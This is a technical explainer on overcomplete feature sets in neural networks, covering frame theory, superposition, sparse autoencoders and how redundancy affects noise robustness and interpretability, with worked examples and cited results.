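# Overcomplete feature bases in neural networks: redundancy, robustness to noise, and the cost to interpretability

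## What an overcomplete set of features is

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, one per neuron. An overcomplete set of features describes this list as a weighted sum of directions, with more directions available than there are numbers in the list. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks use such descriptions because many networks seem to represent far more properties of their input than a layer has neurons. The mathematics is older and comes largely from signal processing, where engineers add extra directions to protect against noise. The extra directions also make a network harder to interpret, because the same list of numbers then has many descriptions.

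### Activation vectors and features

For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called its activation vector, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of a small language model that produced d = 512 numbers for each word or piece of a word.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. The working assumption is that every feature has a fixed direction in activation space and, on each input, a strength. French text pushes the activation vector some distance along the French direction. If there is a dog in the text as well, the vector also moves along the dog direction, and the result is the sum of the two moves. Written out for M features, with unit vectors v1 to vM as the directions, a1 to aM as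 the strengths and b as a constant offset:

x ≈ b + a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + aM·vM

The linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features as directions, is an unproven assumption with some evidence behind it. The evidence goes back to word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), where adding and subtracting vectors gave sensible results. Bricken and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, in which Li and colleagues found a network whose features did not seem to be directions. Nanda and colleagues then found a different reading of the features under which they were. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

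### More directions than dimensions

In a plane, any two vectors that do not lie on one line form a basis. Every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two, with exactly one pair of weights (coefficients). Both vectors are needed, because either one alone spans only a line. A set of vectors is overcomplete when it spans the space and would still span it with some vector removed. *The Art of Frame Theory* gives essentially this definition.

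Three unit vectors in the plane make the smallest interesting example, and they will do for most of what follows:

f1 = (0, 1), f2 = (−0.866, −0.5), f3 = (0.866, −0.5)

The three vectors f1, f2 and f3 have equal length and point up, down to the left and down to the right, 120 degrees apart. Engineers call them the Mercedes-Benz frame, after the car badge. Any two of them span the plane, so the third is redundant. Because the three vectors sum to zero, adding the same number t to all three coefficients of a point adds t·(f1 + f2 + f3) = 0 and leaves the point unchanged. The point f1 therefore has the coefficients (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1), (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and infinitely many others.

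One classical rule for choosing among them takes the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which here are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Morgenshtern and Bölcskei (2011), in *A Short Course on Frame Theory*, prove that the standard reconstruction formula always returns this choice. But it uses all three vectors, even though the point coincides with one of them. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) describe the point with that vector alone, and most of the work on neural networks looks for such short descriptions.

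Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete linear basis", and "overcomplete basis" is now the usual term in the field. Strictly, the term is a contradiction, because the members of a basis must be linearly independent and more than d vectors in d dimensions never are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) uses a more exact phrase for the same thing, "overcomplete set of directions". "Dictionary" is a neutral word for a collection of M directions used to build activation vectors.

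Mathematicians have a stricter word, frame, for a spanning set, possibly redundant, that allows stable reconstruction. The definition asks for two positive constants A and B such that, for every vector x,

A·‖x‖² ≤ ⟨x, g1⟩² + … + ⟨x, gM⟩² ≤ B·‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and ⟨x, g⟩ is the inner product, which for a unit vector g measures how far x reaches along g. The lower bound rules out a vector x that is long and yet leaves almost no trace in the inner products. The upper bound stops the inner products from blowing up. In a finite-dimensional space any finite spanning set passes this test, though A may be uncomfortably small. When A equals B the frame is tight, meaning that it covers all directions equally. The three vectors at 120 degrees are tight with A = B = 3/2, which is easy to check: for x = (0, 1) the squared inner products are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, for x = (1, 0) they are 0,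 0.75 and 0.75, and both lists add up to 1.5. To get x back from its three inner products, multiply each by its vector, add, and divide by 1.5.

### Two ratios that are both 1.5

The same three vectors can play two quite different parts in a network, and the difference matters more than anything else in this section.

Suppose first that a layer has three neurons and has to carry two quantities, x1 and x2. Let each neuron output the inner product of (x1, x2) with one of the three vectors. The outputs are

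x2, −0.866·x1 − 0.5·x2, 0.866·x1 − 0.5·x2

and they always sum to zero. If one neuron goes dead, its value is simply minus the sum of the other two, and nothing is lost. Activation space has three dimensions here, while clean activation vectors occupy only a plane inside it. The room off the plane is spare, and it can soak up part of any noise. Call N/r the redundancy ratio, the number of neurons N used to carry r independent quantities. In this layer it is 3/2.

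Now suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, with strengths a1, a2 and a3. It can give each feature one of the three vectors as its direction, so that the activation vector is a1·f1 + a2·f2 + a3·f3. The overcompleteness ratio, M/d, is the number of feature directions per activation dimension, and here it is again 3/2. But the activation space is only a plane, and the features use all of it. The strengths (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both produce the zero activation vector, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Storing more features than dimensions along overlapping directions is called superposition, and the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another is called interference.

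| | Spare neurons | Crowded features |
|---|---|---|
| What the layer carries | 2 quantities | 3 features |
| Neurons | 3 | 2 |
| Ratio | N/r = 1.5 | M/d = 1.5 |
| Part played by f1, f2, f3 | weights with which each neuron reads the two quantities | directions along which the layer stores the features |
| Room left for noise | one dimension | none |

Both cases use the same table of six numbers, which expands two numbers into three when used forwards and compresses three into two when used backwards.

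The common claim that overcomplete representations are robust has solid support in signal processing. *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) gives the usual reasons, which are that spreading information over more vectors guards against lost coefficients and reduces the effect of noise. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, also list robustness when coding precision is limited as one advantage of overcomplete codes. In these arguments, though, the noise affects coefficients that are themselves transmitted or stored and that outnumber the signal's dimensions, as in the layer with three neurons and two quantities.

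With features in superposition, the network instead stores the activation vector, so noise falls on the d neurons, and a reader (or a later layer) must work out the M coefficients from them. Applying the engineers' conclusion to this case replaces N/r with M/d without saying so. This mistake is easy to make because the same description of redundancy fits both layers equally well. According to *A quantitative notion of redundancy for finite frames* (2009), the only precise measure of redundancy then in use was the number of frame vectors per dimension.

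*Readout Representation* (2025) also concerns the first ratio, though it doesn't use the name. In a toy model, it maps each stimulus into a neural space with more dimensions than the stimulus has, and argues that the stimulus should then be recoverable even after a perturbation moves the activation vector off its usual surface. This argument supports having extra neurons, but it gives no reason to expect a layer of fixed width to become more robust as it represents more features. According to Shi and colleagues, the overcompleteness ratio counts candidate directions and does not by itself determine what can be recovered.

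### Sparsity, and neurons with several meanings

A network can usefully squeeze three features into two dimensions, even though some combinations then become unreadable, because most features are absent most of the time. A passage of text is seldom in Korean, about a dog, and part of a web request all at once. If k is the number of features active on one input, a code is sparse when k is far below M. In the layer with two neurons, if only one feature is active at a time, the activation vector lies along f1, f2 or f3, so anyone who knows the three directions can tell which feature is active and how strongly.

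Interpreting a network neuron by neuron often fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In the language model of Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons must serve several features.

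However, a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic in other ways. Shi and colleagues give the simplest example. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition.

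Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can end up with more than one meaning, which they found while trying to build networks free of superposition. A network might have a single on-off neuron to represent four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings. The team had forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case with one neuron active at a time, and still got neurons they could not interpret cleanly. They abandoned that approach and began decomposing networks after training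 instead.

### From frames to sparse autoencoders

Richard Duffin and Albert Schaeffer introduced frames in a 1952 paper on nonharmonic Fourier series, which build functions out of waves whose frequencies are not the usual whole-number multiples of a base frequency. Frames remained a specialised subject until wavelets brought them into signal processing in the 1980s. In those applications, an engineer typically designs the vectors. In a 1997 paper on vision, Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead learned the set of vectors, or dictionary, from data. They looked for an overcomplete set of patterns that could represent each of many small patches of natural photographs as a sum of only a few patterns. The patterns they found looked like short oriented edges, much like the stimuli that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

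Those early dictionaries were about twice overcomplete. In 2009 Olshausen and colleagues used dictionaries up to ten times overcomplete and found round blobs, gratings and other patterns alongside the edges. The ratio depends on how dimensions are counted. Each patch had 16 × 16 = 256 pixels and the largest dictionary had 1,024 patterns, a ratio of four, but they called it tenfold because filtering had left only about 100 independent dimensions in each patch.

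In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models, using activation vectors instead of image patches. Huben and colleagues did the same that year, and their paper appeared at a conference in 2024. Both groups used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

1. The encoder takes an activation vector x, subtracts an offset, and computes M numbers from it, one for each dictionary entry. Each number is an inner product with a learned weight vector, plus a learned constant.
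2. A nonlinear step sets most of these numbers to zero. In the original design this is a ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. The results z1 to zM are the activations of the latents, as the learned entries are called.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, adds everything up, and puts the offset back. The sum is the reconstruction x̂.

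In symbols, z = ReLU(We·(x − bd) + be) and x̂ = Wd·z + bd, where the columns of Wd are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z1| + … + |zM|)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the code's total activation, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. Olshausen and colleagues minimised nearly the same objective for images, but they found the coefficients with an iterative search for each patch, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one quick pass.

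For example, if the three vectors serve as both the dictionary and the encoder weights, the offsets are zero, and the input is x = 2·f1, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2·f1. The code (3, 1, 1) would rebuild the same point, but its penalty in the second term is 5λ rather than 2λ. Infinitely many codes minimize the first term, and among them the penalty is smallest for (2, 0, 0), which has the fewest active features.

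The penalty also tends to make a trained SAE of this kind report strengths somewhat below their true values. If z is the activation of the first latent, the loss on this input is (2·1 − z)² + λ·z, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2 rather than at the true value of 2. The SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of a dictionary direction and halving the activation, so implementations commonly hold the directions at unit length.

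Later designs change the second step. TopK, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) credits to Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the others. Choosing k sets the sparsity directly, so the L1 penalty is optional. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold and passes larger numbers through. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its behaviour as nearly on-off.

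Stronger methods for finding sparse codes existed in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large amounts of data (theirs trained on 8 billion activation vectors). They were also concerned that a very powerful search might find features the network has no way of using, since finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general and the network is surely not doing it. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the network, so it should recover roughly what a layer could.

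A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why sparsity makes latents better candidates than arbitrary directions. If two latents were active on every input, rotating the pair within their shared plane would allow an equally good reconstruction of the data, so neither direction would mean much on its own. If inputs tend to activate one latent at a time, most rotations make the activations less sparse, which makes particular directions preferable. But Zhao adds that, without further assumptions, no amount of training for sparsity can reliably separate two network features that always occur together.

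The loss does not fix the size of the dictionary either. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, so the ratio M/d ranged from 1 to 256. They did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents.

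## How redundant coefficients reduce noise

Suppose that in the layer where three neurons carry two quantities, each neuron's output includes an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². Anyone who knows the three vectors f1, f2 and f3 can then estimate x1 and x2 more accurately than from two equally noisy neurons that carry x1 and x2 directly.

### Averaging over extra neurons

The general case has N neurons and r quantities. Neuron i outputs yi = ⟨x, gi⟩ + ni, where ni is its error and the unit vectors g1 to gN form a tight frame. The frame constant A is then N/r, because the N unit vectors spread a total coverage of N equally over r dimensions. With this constant, the standard reconstruction is

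x̂ = (r/N)·(y1·g1 + … + yN·gN)

Without noise this returns x exactly, so the estimation error is (r/N)·(n1·g1 + … + nN·gN). Its squared length contains N terms of the form ni², each with an average of s². It also contains cross terms ni·nj·⟨gi, gj⟩, which average to zero because the errors are independent. Therefore

expected squared error = (r/N)²·N·s² = r²·s²/N

For the three vectors, the error is 4s²/3, compared with 2s² for an orthonormal basis, where N = r = 2. Doubling the number of neurons halves the error.

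Goyal, Kovačević and Kelner (2001), in *Quantized Frame Expansions with Erasures*, derive the same formula, stated per component, and prove that among frames of unit vectors the tight ones have the smallest error under this kind of reconstruction. In their proof, the error is s² times the sum of 1/λ over the principal directions, where λ is the frame's coverage of a direction. The coverages always add up to N, so the sum is smallest when they are equal. For example, two perpendicular vectors and a third halfway between them have coverages of 2 and 1, which gives an error of 1.5s². The vectors at 120 degrees have coverages of 1.5 and 1.5, which gives an error of about 1.33s².

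The spare dimension does not account for the whole improvement. The noise on three neurons has a total variance of 3s². Clean outputs lie in a plane, so the reconstruction can discard the noise perpendicular to that plane, leaving 2s². This only matches the orthonormal basis, which has no third neuron to add noise.

The rest of the gain comes from signal energy. The squared outputs of the three neurons add up to 1.5·‖x‖², compared with ‖x‖² for the basis. Reconstruction divides by 1.5, which returns the signal to its proper size and shrinks the noise. If every output is first multiplied by √(r/N), which is 0.816 here, the total signal energy equals that of the basis and the error returns to r·s² = 2s². Two perpendicular neurons with their outputs multiplied by 1.22 would also reach an error of 4s²/3.

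Extra neurons therefore help against this kind of noise when a limit on each neuron, such as a maximum output or a fixed precision, prevents it from producing a stronger signal. If the limit applies to the layer's total energy, spreading the same quantities over more neurons does not help.

Rounding is a common example of fixed precision, and the one Goyal and colleagues had in mind. If a device rounds each output to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, the rounding error behaves roughly like random noise of variance Δ²/12. The true value also always lies within half a step of the rounded one. A reconstruction that is consistent with all N of these intervals can have an error inversely proportional to the square of the redundancy ratio N/r, rather than to the ratio itself. When Goyal and colleagues tried this on 500 random frames of 32 vectors in four dimensions, the average error was about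 0.6 times what the formula for linear reconstruction predicts.

### Noise that neurons share

Independent errors are essential to the derivation, since the cross terms vanish only if errors on different neurons are uncorrelated. The effect of correlation is easiest to see when r = 1 and all N neurons report the same quantity. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the mean of the outputs has a squared error of

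s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.1, a hundred neurons reduce the error to 0.109s², compared with 0.01s² if their noise were independent. Adding more neurons can't reduce the error below 0.1s², the same error as ten neurons with independent noise.

Correlation between errors can also help. If f1, f2 and f3 describe the layer and all three neurons have the same error, the error cancels completely in the reconstruction because the vectors sum to zero. Geometrically, this error is perpendicular to the plane of clean outputs, so the reconstruction discards it.

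The harmful kind of noise lies within that plane. Suppose the neurons receive x + e instead of x. Neuron i then outputs ⟨x, gi⟩ + ⟨e, gi⟩, exactly as it would if x had changed, and the reconstruction returns x + e. If each component of e has variance s², so does the error on each neuron, but the total squared error of the reconstruction is r·s² however large N is. In a deep network, an error in one layer's output reaches the next layer in this form. Adding neurons to the next layer can average out noise that arises there, but it cannot remove noise already mixed with the signal.

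### A model of noisy visual neurons

This problem matters to neuroscientists because the visual cortex has many more neurons than inputs from the retina, and a single neuron is unreliable. An influential theory holds that the early visual system removes redundancy. Neighboring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, and an efficient code would replace them with statistically independent units. But if the units are independent, the others can't be used to correct a noisy one. In *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set*, Doi and Lewicki built a model that removes redundancy from the input and adds some back to the code, in the proportion that works best for the noise.

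In the model, a linear encoder turns an image patch into the outputs of a set of units, independent noise is added to each output, and a linear decoder reconstructs the patch. Training minimizes the reconstruction error and encourages sparse outputs. A third term in the objective keeps the variance of each unit's signal close to a fixed value, because otherwise the encoder could make the noise negligible by scaling up its outputs. Noise of 80% means that the noise variance on each unit is 80% of the signal variance.

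Doi and Lewicki first tried two units on two-dimensional toy data. Without noise, the units picked out the data's two independent sources. At 80% noise, they became nearly identical, both following the direction in which the data varied most. Increasing the number of units from two to 16 reduced the reconstruction error from 32.2% of the data's variance to 6.8%.

They then used 8 × 8 pixel patches from 62 photographs. Subtracting the mean brightness left 63 dimensions, so a code had 63 units at a ratio of one and 504 at a ratio of eight. The table gives the errors they found at 80% noise. The last row, for comparison, comes from applying the averaging formula to a tight frame after whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction.

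| Units per input dimension | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the learned code | 23.8% | 15.5% | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| Averaging formula, whitened input | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

At a ratio of one, where there are no extra units, the learned code has a much lower error than plain averaging. It uses its limited capacity on coarse patterns, which account for most of the variance in photographs, and nearly ignores fine detail. A code from independent component analysis, a standard method for finding independent units, treated all directions equally and had an error of 82.7% at the same noise level. As the number of units grows, the learned code can also represent fine detail, and its advantage over plain averaging shrinks.

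These results also show a fairly direct sign of averaging. Eight times as many units at 80% noise gave an error of 6.2%, close to the 6.5% from the original number at 10% noise. Eight noisy units together were about as accurate as one unit with an eighth of the noise. They had eight times the total signal energy, as the energy condition requires, because the objective fixed the variance of each unit rather than that of the whole population.

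The model is an incomplete account of the visual cortex. Its units covered about one octave of spatial frequency (the fineness of the pattern to which a unit responds), while Doi and Lewicki cite measurements of two or three octaves in real cells. The result about noise doesn't depend on matching those measurements. A follow-up by Doi, Balcan and Lewicki, *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, treats the same problem as sending a multidimensional signal through a set of noisy channels, an approach close to engineers' use of frames.

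### Losing a neuron

A neuron can also fail completely. If one of two perpendicular neurons fails, the layer loses one of the two quantities. The three-neuron layer can lose a neuron and still recover both quantities, but if there is noise, the estimates are less accurate than before the failure.

Suppose the neuron with vector f1 = (0, 1) is missing. The other two output −0.866·x1 − 0.5·x2 and 0.866·x1 − 0.5·x2, plus noise. Their difference, divided by 1.732, gives x1 with an error variance of 2s²/3. The negative of their sum gives x2 with an error variance of 2s². The total is 8s²/3, which is twice the error with all three neurons and a third more than the error with two perpendicular neurons. The remaining vectors both point mostly along the x1 axis, so they measure x2 poorly.

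Goyal and colleagues show that losing one coefficient of any tight frame of unit vectors multiplies the error by

1 + 1/(N − r)

no matter which coefficient it is. For three neurons and two quantities the factor is 2. For 200 neurons and 100 quantities it is 1.01. Tight frames also have the smallest error after one loss, both on average and in the worst case. The frame with two perpendicular vectors and a third halfway between them does better than the tight one if the third vector is lost (2s²), but much worse if either of the others is (4s²).

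Several losses are harder to guard against than one. If the missing vectors are perpendicular to one another, e losses multiply the error by 1 + e/(N − r), and otherwise the factor is larger. A tight frame can also stop spanning the space even when enough vectors remain to span it in principle. Goyal and colleagues give an example of five unit vectors that form a tight frame in three dimensions, where removing a particular two leaves the other three in a plane. Frames built from evenly spaced sine and cosine waves avoid this problem and still span the space after any N − r losses.

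Their own application was sending data over the internet, where packets are sometimes lost. In one example, a sender transmits pairs of numbers, each number with a variance of 1, in three packets. With a parity code, the first packet carries x1 rounded to eight bits, the second carries x2 rounded the same way, and the third carries the bitwise exclusive-or of the two, so the receiver can recover either number from the other two packets. The alternative is to send the three frame coefficients, also at eight bits each. The squared errors per number are as follows.

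| Packets that arrive | Parity code | Frame coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.000088 | 0.000058 |
| Any two | 0.000088 | 0.00012 |
| Only the first or only the second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the third | 1 | 0.5 |

The parity code is better if exactly one packet is lost, since it was designed for that case, but its third packet is useless when every packet arrives or when it arrives alone. Every frame coefficient adds some information to the others. The better design depends on how often packets fail.

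All of these figures assume that the receiver can identify the missing coefficient and adjust the reconstruction for it. A later layer of a neural network has fixed weights and usually just receives a zero. In the three-neuron layer, take the input x = f1, for which the clean outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first neuron goes dead, the unadjusted reconstruction returns f1/3, losing two thirds of the signal in that direction. In general, the fixed reconstruction loses a fraction r/N of the signal along the dead neuron's vector, which is a tenth at a redundancy ratio of ten. Dropout deliberately creates this situation by switching neurons off at random during training.

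### Denoising with a sparse code

Averaging out noise across neurons and tolerating the loss of a neuron both require spare neurons, which a layer in superposition may not have. But if few features are active at a time, noise can be removed without spare neurons.

Suppose an activation vector is a weighted sum of k dictionary directions, and each of its d coordinates has independent noise of variance s². The total noise variance is d·s². If the active directions are known, replacing the noisy vector with the nearest point in the k-dimensional space they span removes all the noise perpendicular to that space and leaves k·s². With d = 512 and k = 10, the total falls from 512s² to 10s².

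These figures are for the activation vector. Errors in the feature strengths are somewhat larger if the active directions overlap. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) shows that the squared errors total at most 1.5·k·s² if k is below 1/(3μ), where μ is the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute inner product between any two of its unit vectors.

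Usually, nobody knows in advance which entries are active. The obvious way to find out is to take the inner product of the noisy vector with every dictionary direction. Noise alone gives each of these M inner products a standard deviation of s, and the largest of M such random numbers is typically about s·√(2 ln M). For M = 4096 that is 4.1s. A threshold that keeps out nearly all false entries must therefore sit at about this height, and it may miss an active feature whose strength is just below. Each miss adds up to 2·ln M·s² to the squared error, so for k features the cost is roughly

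k·s²·2·ln M = 10·16.6·s² = 166s²

This is much worse than 10s² but still only a third of the original 512s².

Some logarithmic factor is unavoidable when the positions are unknown, as Ben-Haim and colleagues note. They prove a bound of nearly this form for orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that picks the direction most aligned with the vector, fits its strength, subtracts the result, and repeats the process on what is left, refitting all the strengths each time. With high probability the squared error in the strengths is at most

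2·(1 + α)·ln M·k·s² / (1 − (k − 1)·μ)²

where α is a positive constant, and a larger α makes the bound looser but more certain to hold. The bound also requires the weakest active feature to stand clear of the noise: its strength times 1 − (2k − 1)·μ must be at least 2s·√(2(1 + α)·ln M). In simulations with little noise, the method found the right entries and came close to the error possible with known positions.

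Random noise makes these savings possible, because on average only a fraction k/d of its energy falls in the space of the active directions. Guarantees that cover every possible noise vector have to be weaker. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, prove the best-known one. They start from the fact that finding a code in an overcomplete dictionary is unstable in general, so that a tiny change in the data can produce a completely different code. Their theorem gives conditions under which this cannot happen:

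- The noiseless vector has a code with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries.
- The noise vector has length at most ε.
- The method returns the sparsest code that reproduces the noisy vector to within a distance δ, where δ is at least ε.

The list of strengths it returns then differs from the true one by a distance of at most

(ε + δ) / √(1 − μ·(2k − 1))

For example, Ben-Haim and colleagues used a dictionary of 512 directions in 256 dimensions with μ = 1/16. For this dictionary, the theorem covers up to eight active entries, and for five entries with δ = ε it limits the error to about 3ε. Donoho and colleagues also treat the more practical L1 penalty, for which their guarantee covers only half as many entries, in this case four. They also show that if the L1 method is set for more noise than is present, under suitable conditions every entry it uses belongs to the true code, though it may leave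 out some real entries.

An error of 3ε is larger than the noise, so the theorem guarantees stability but not denoising. Ben-Haim and colleagues explain that no method could guarantee more, because worst-case noise can lie entirely within the space spanned by the active directions, where even someone who knew which directions were active could not tell it from signal.

The conditions are also hard to meet for a dictionary the size of an SAE's. With k = 10, the guarantee from Donoho and colleagues requires a coherence below 1/19, or 0.053. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest pair has an inner product of about 0.23, which would limit the guarantee to two active entries. These theorems therefore do not guarantee the figure of 166s², which is an estimate of typical behavior.

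Two findings suggest that the strict sparsity limits come partly from the proof methods. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, extend the stability result to every code sparse enough to be guaranteed unique, which is usually a far wider range. Their error bound never gets worse as the code gets sparser. Ben-Haim and colleagues ran simulations with a dictionary of coherence 1/16, where their guarantees for L1 methods ended at five active entries. When they raised the number to 30, the error grew gradually, with no sudden breakdown. The simulation results are averages over random cases, though, and particular combinations of features could still produce much larger errors.

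The exception in the simulations was simple thresholding, which computes all the inner products once and keeps the k largest before fitting the strengths. Its error stopped falling even as the noise went to zero, because interference from strong features can hide a weak one, and the method does not subtract the strong features and recompute the inner products. An SAE with a TopK step also chooses its entries in one pass, but its encoder weights are learned and need not equal the dictionary directions, which may reduce the problem.

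If k stays the same, enlarging the dictionary from 512 entries to 4,096 raises 2·ln M from 12.5 to 16.6 and the estimated error by a third, before counting any extra interference. A larger dictionary therefore helps with noise only if it makes the codes sparser. If the activation vectors that need 10 entries from the large dictionary needed 100 from an orthonormal basis, the estimated error for the basis would be about 1,250s², and it would be better to leave the noisy vector unchanged.

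## How packing in more features uses up the noise margin

A layer with fewer neurons than useful features can either leave some features out or store features along overlapping directions. Overlap makes every reading of a feature less accurate, so it takes less noise to make a reading wrong. Whether training still produces overlap depends mainly on how often features are active at the same time.

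### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice in a very small network. Its input is a list a of M feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into an activation vector x = W·a with only d entries, so column wi of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The network then reads the strengths back using the same directions, a bias for each feature, and a ReLU:

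a′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·x + b) = ReLU(WᵀW·a + b)

Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors of all features, each weighted by the feature's importance Ii. After training, a direction wi with length near 1 means the network stores feature i, and a length of zero means it ignores the feature.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

Σ Ii·(1 − ‖wi‖²)² + Σ Ij·(wi·wj)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap. Making features rarer scales both down together, so the best solution stays the same: perpendicular directions for the d most important features and nothing for the rest.

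With the ReLU, the number of features the network stores and how it arranges them depend on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of varying importance. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

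Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two on-off features, each on with probability p, share a single number x = a1 − a2. Reading them as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives the right answer unless both are on, when x is zero and both seem to be off. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature alone and always reporting zero for the other. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. A linear readout does not benefit from the features being rare here, because it leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained whatever p is.

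If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1, dropping the second gives a loss of I·p, and storing both gives a loss of (1 + I)·p². Storing both is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is 0.5 for equally important features, but only 0.09 if the second is a tenth as important. The arrangement with the lower loss changes at the threshold, so the best solution jumps there. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps both in calculations and in trained networks, and call them phase changes.

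### Negative biases and regular shapes

Each direction in the pentagon has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the correct one. To remove the 0.31s as well, the network needs a negative bias. This also lowers the correct reading, but longer directions can compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the readings after the ReLU are exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four.

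That correction is exact only at strength 1. A feature with strength 0.5 would come out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 would come out as zero. The bias is in effect a threshold that removes weak features along with the interference. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had slight negative biases and, to compensate, directions somewhat longer than 1.

To describe the other arrangements, Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that a feature occupies,

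Di = ‖wi‖² / Σj (ŵi·wj)²

where ŵi is wi scaled to unit length and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, the share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. The shares of all the features cannot add up to more than d.

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions:

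- 3/4, where four features form a tetrahedron
- 2/3, for triangles
- 1/2, for opposite pairs
- 2/5, for pentagons
- 3/8, for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted)

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how points that repel one another spread out on a sphere. Different groups lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regularity is specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block instead.

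Correlations between features also affect how their directions are arranged. In the toy model, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, while features that never occur together get opposite ones. A trained network may therefore have less interference than one would expect from its number of features.

### Strength, interference and noise

To see how interference and noise combine, let the directions be unit vectors v1 to vM, and add noise n with variance s² on each of the d neurons. A reader that takes the inner product of the activation vector with vi gets

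⟨vi, x⟩ = ai + Σj≠i aj·⟨vi, vj⟩ + ⟨vi, n⟩

The three terms are the feature's own strength, the interference from other active features, and the noise. The noise term has variance s² regardless of the number of features or dimensions.

When M exceeds d, some overlap is unavoidable, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Arrange all the inner products ⟨vi, vj⟩ in an M × M matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to M, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal M/d, for a total of M²/d. The diagonal accounts for M of this. The rest, M(M − d)/d, belongs to the M(M − 1) overlaps between different features, so the average squared overlap is at least (M − d)/(d(M − 1)). The largest overlap, or coherence, cannot be smaller than the square root of that average:

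μ ≥ √((M − d) / (d·(M − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute overlap between any two unit vectors in a set. For three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, the bound is 1/2, which is exactly the size of their overlap. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it is 0.041.

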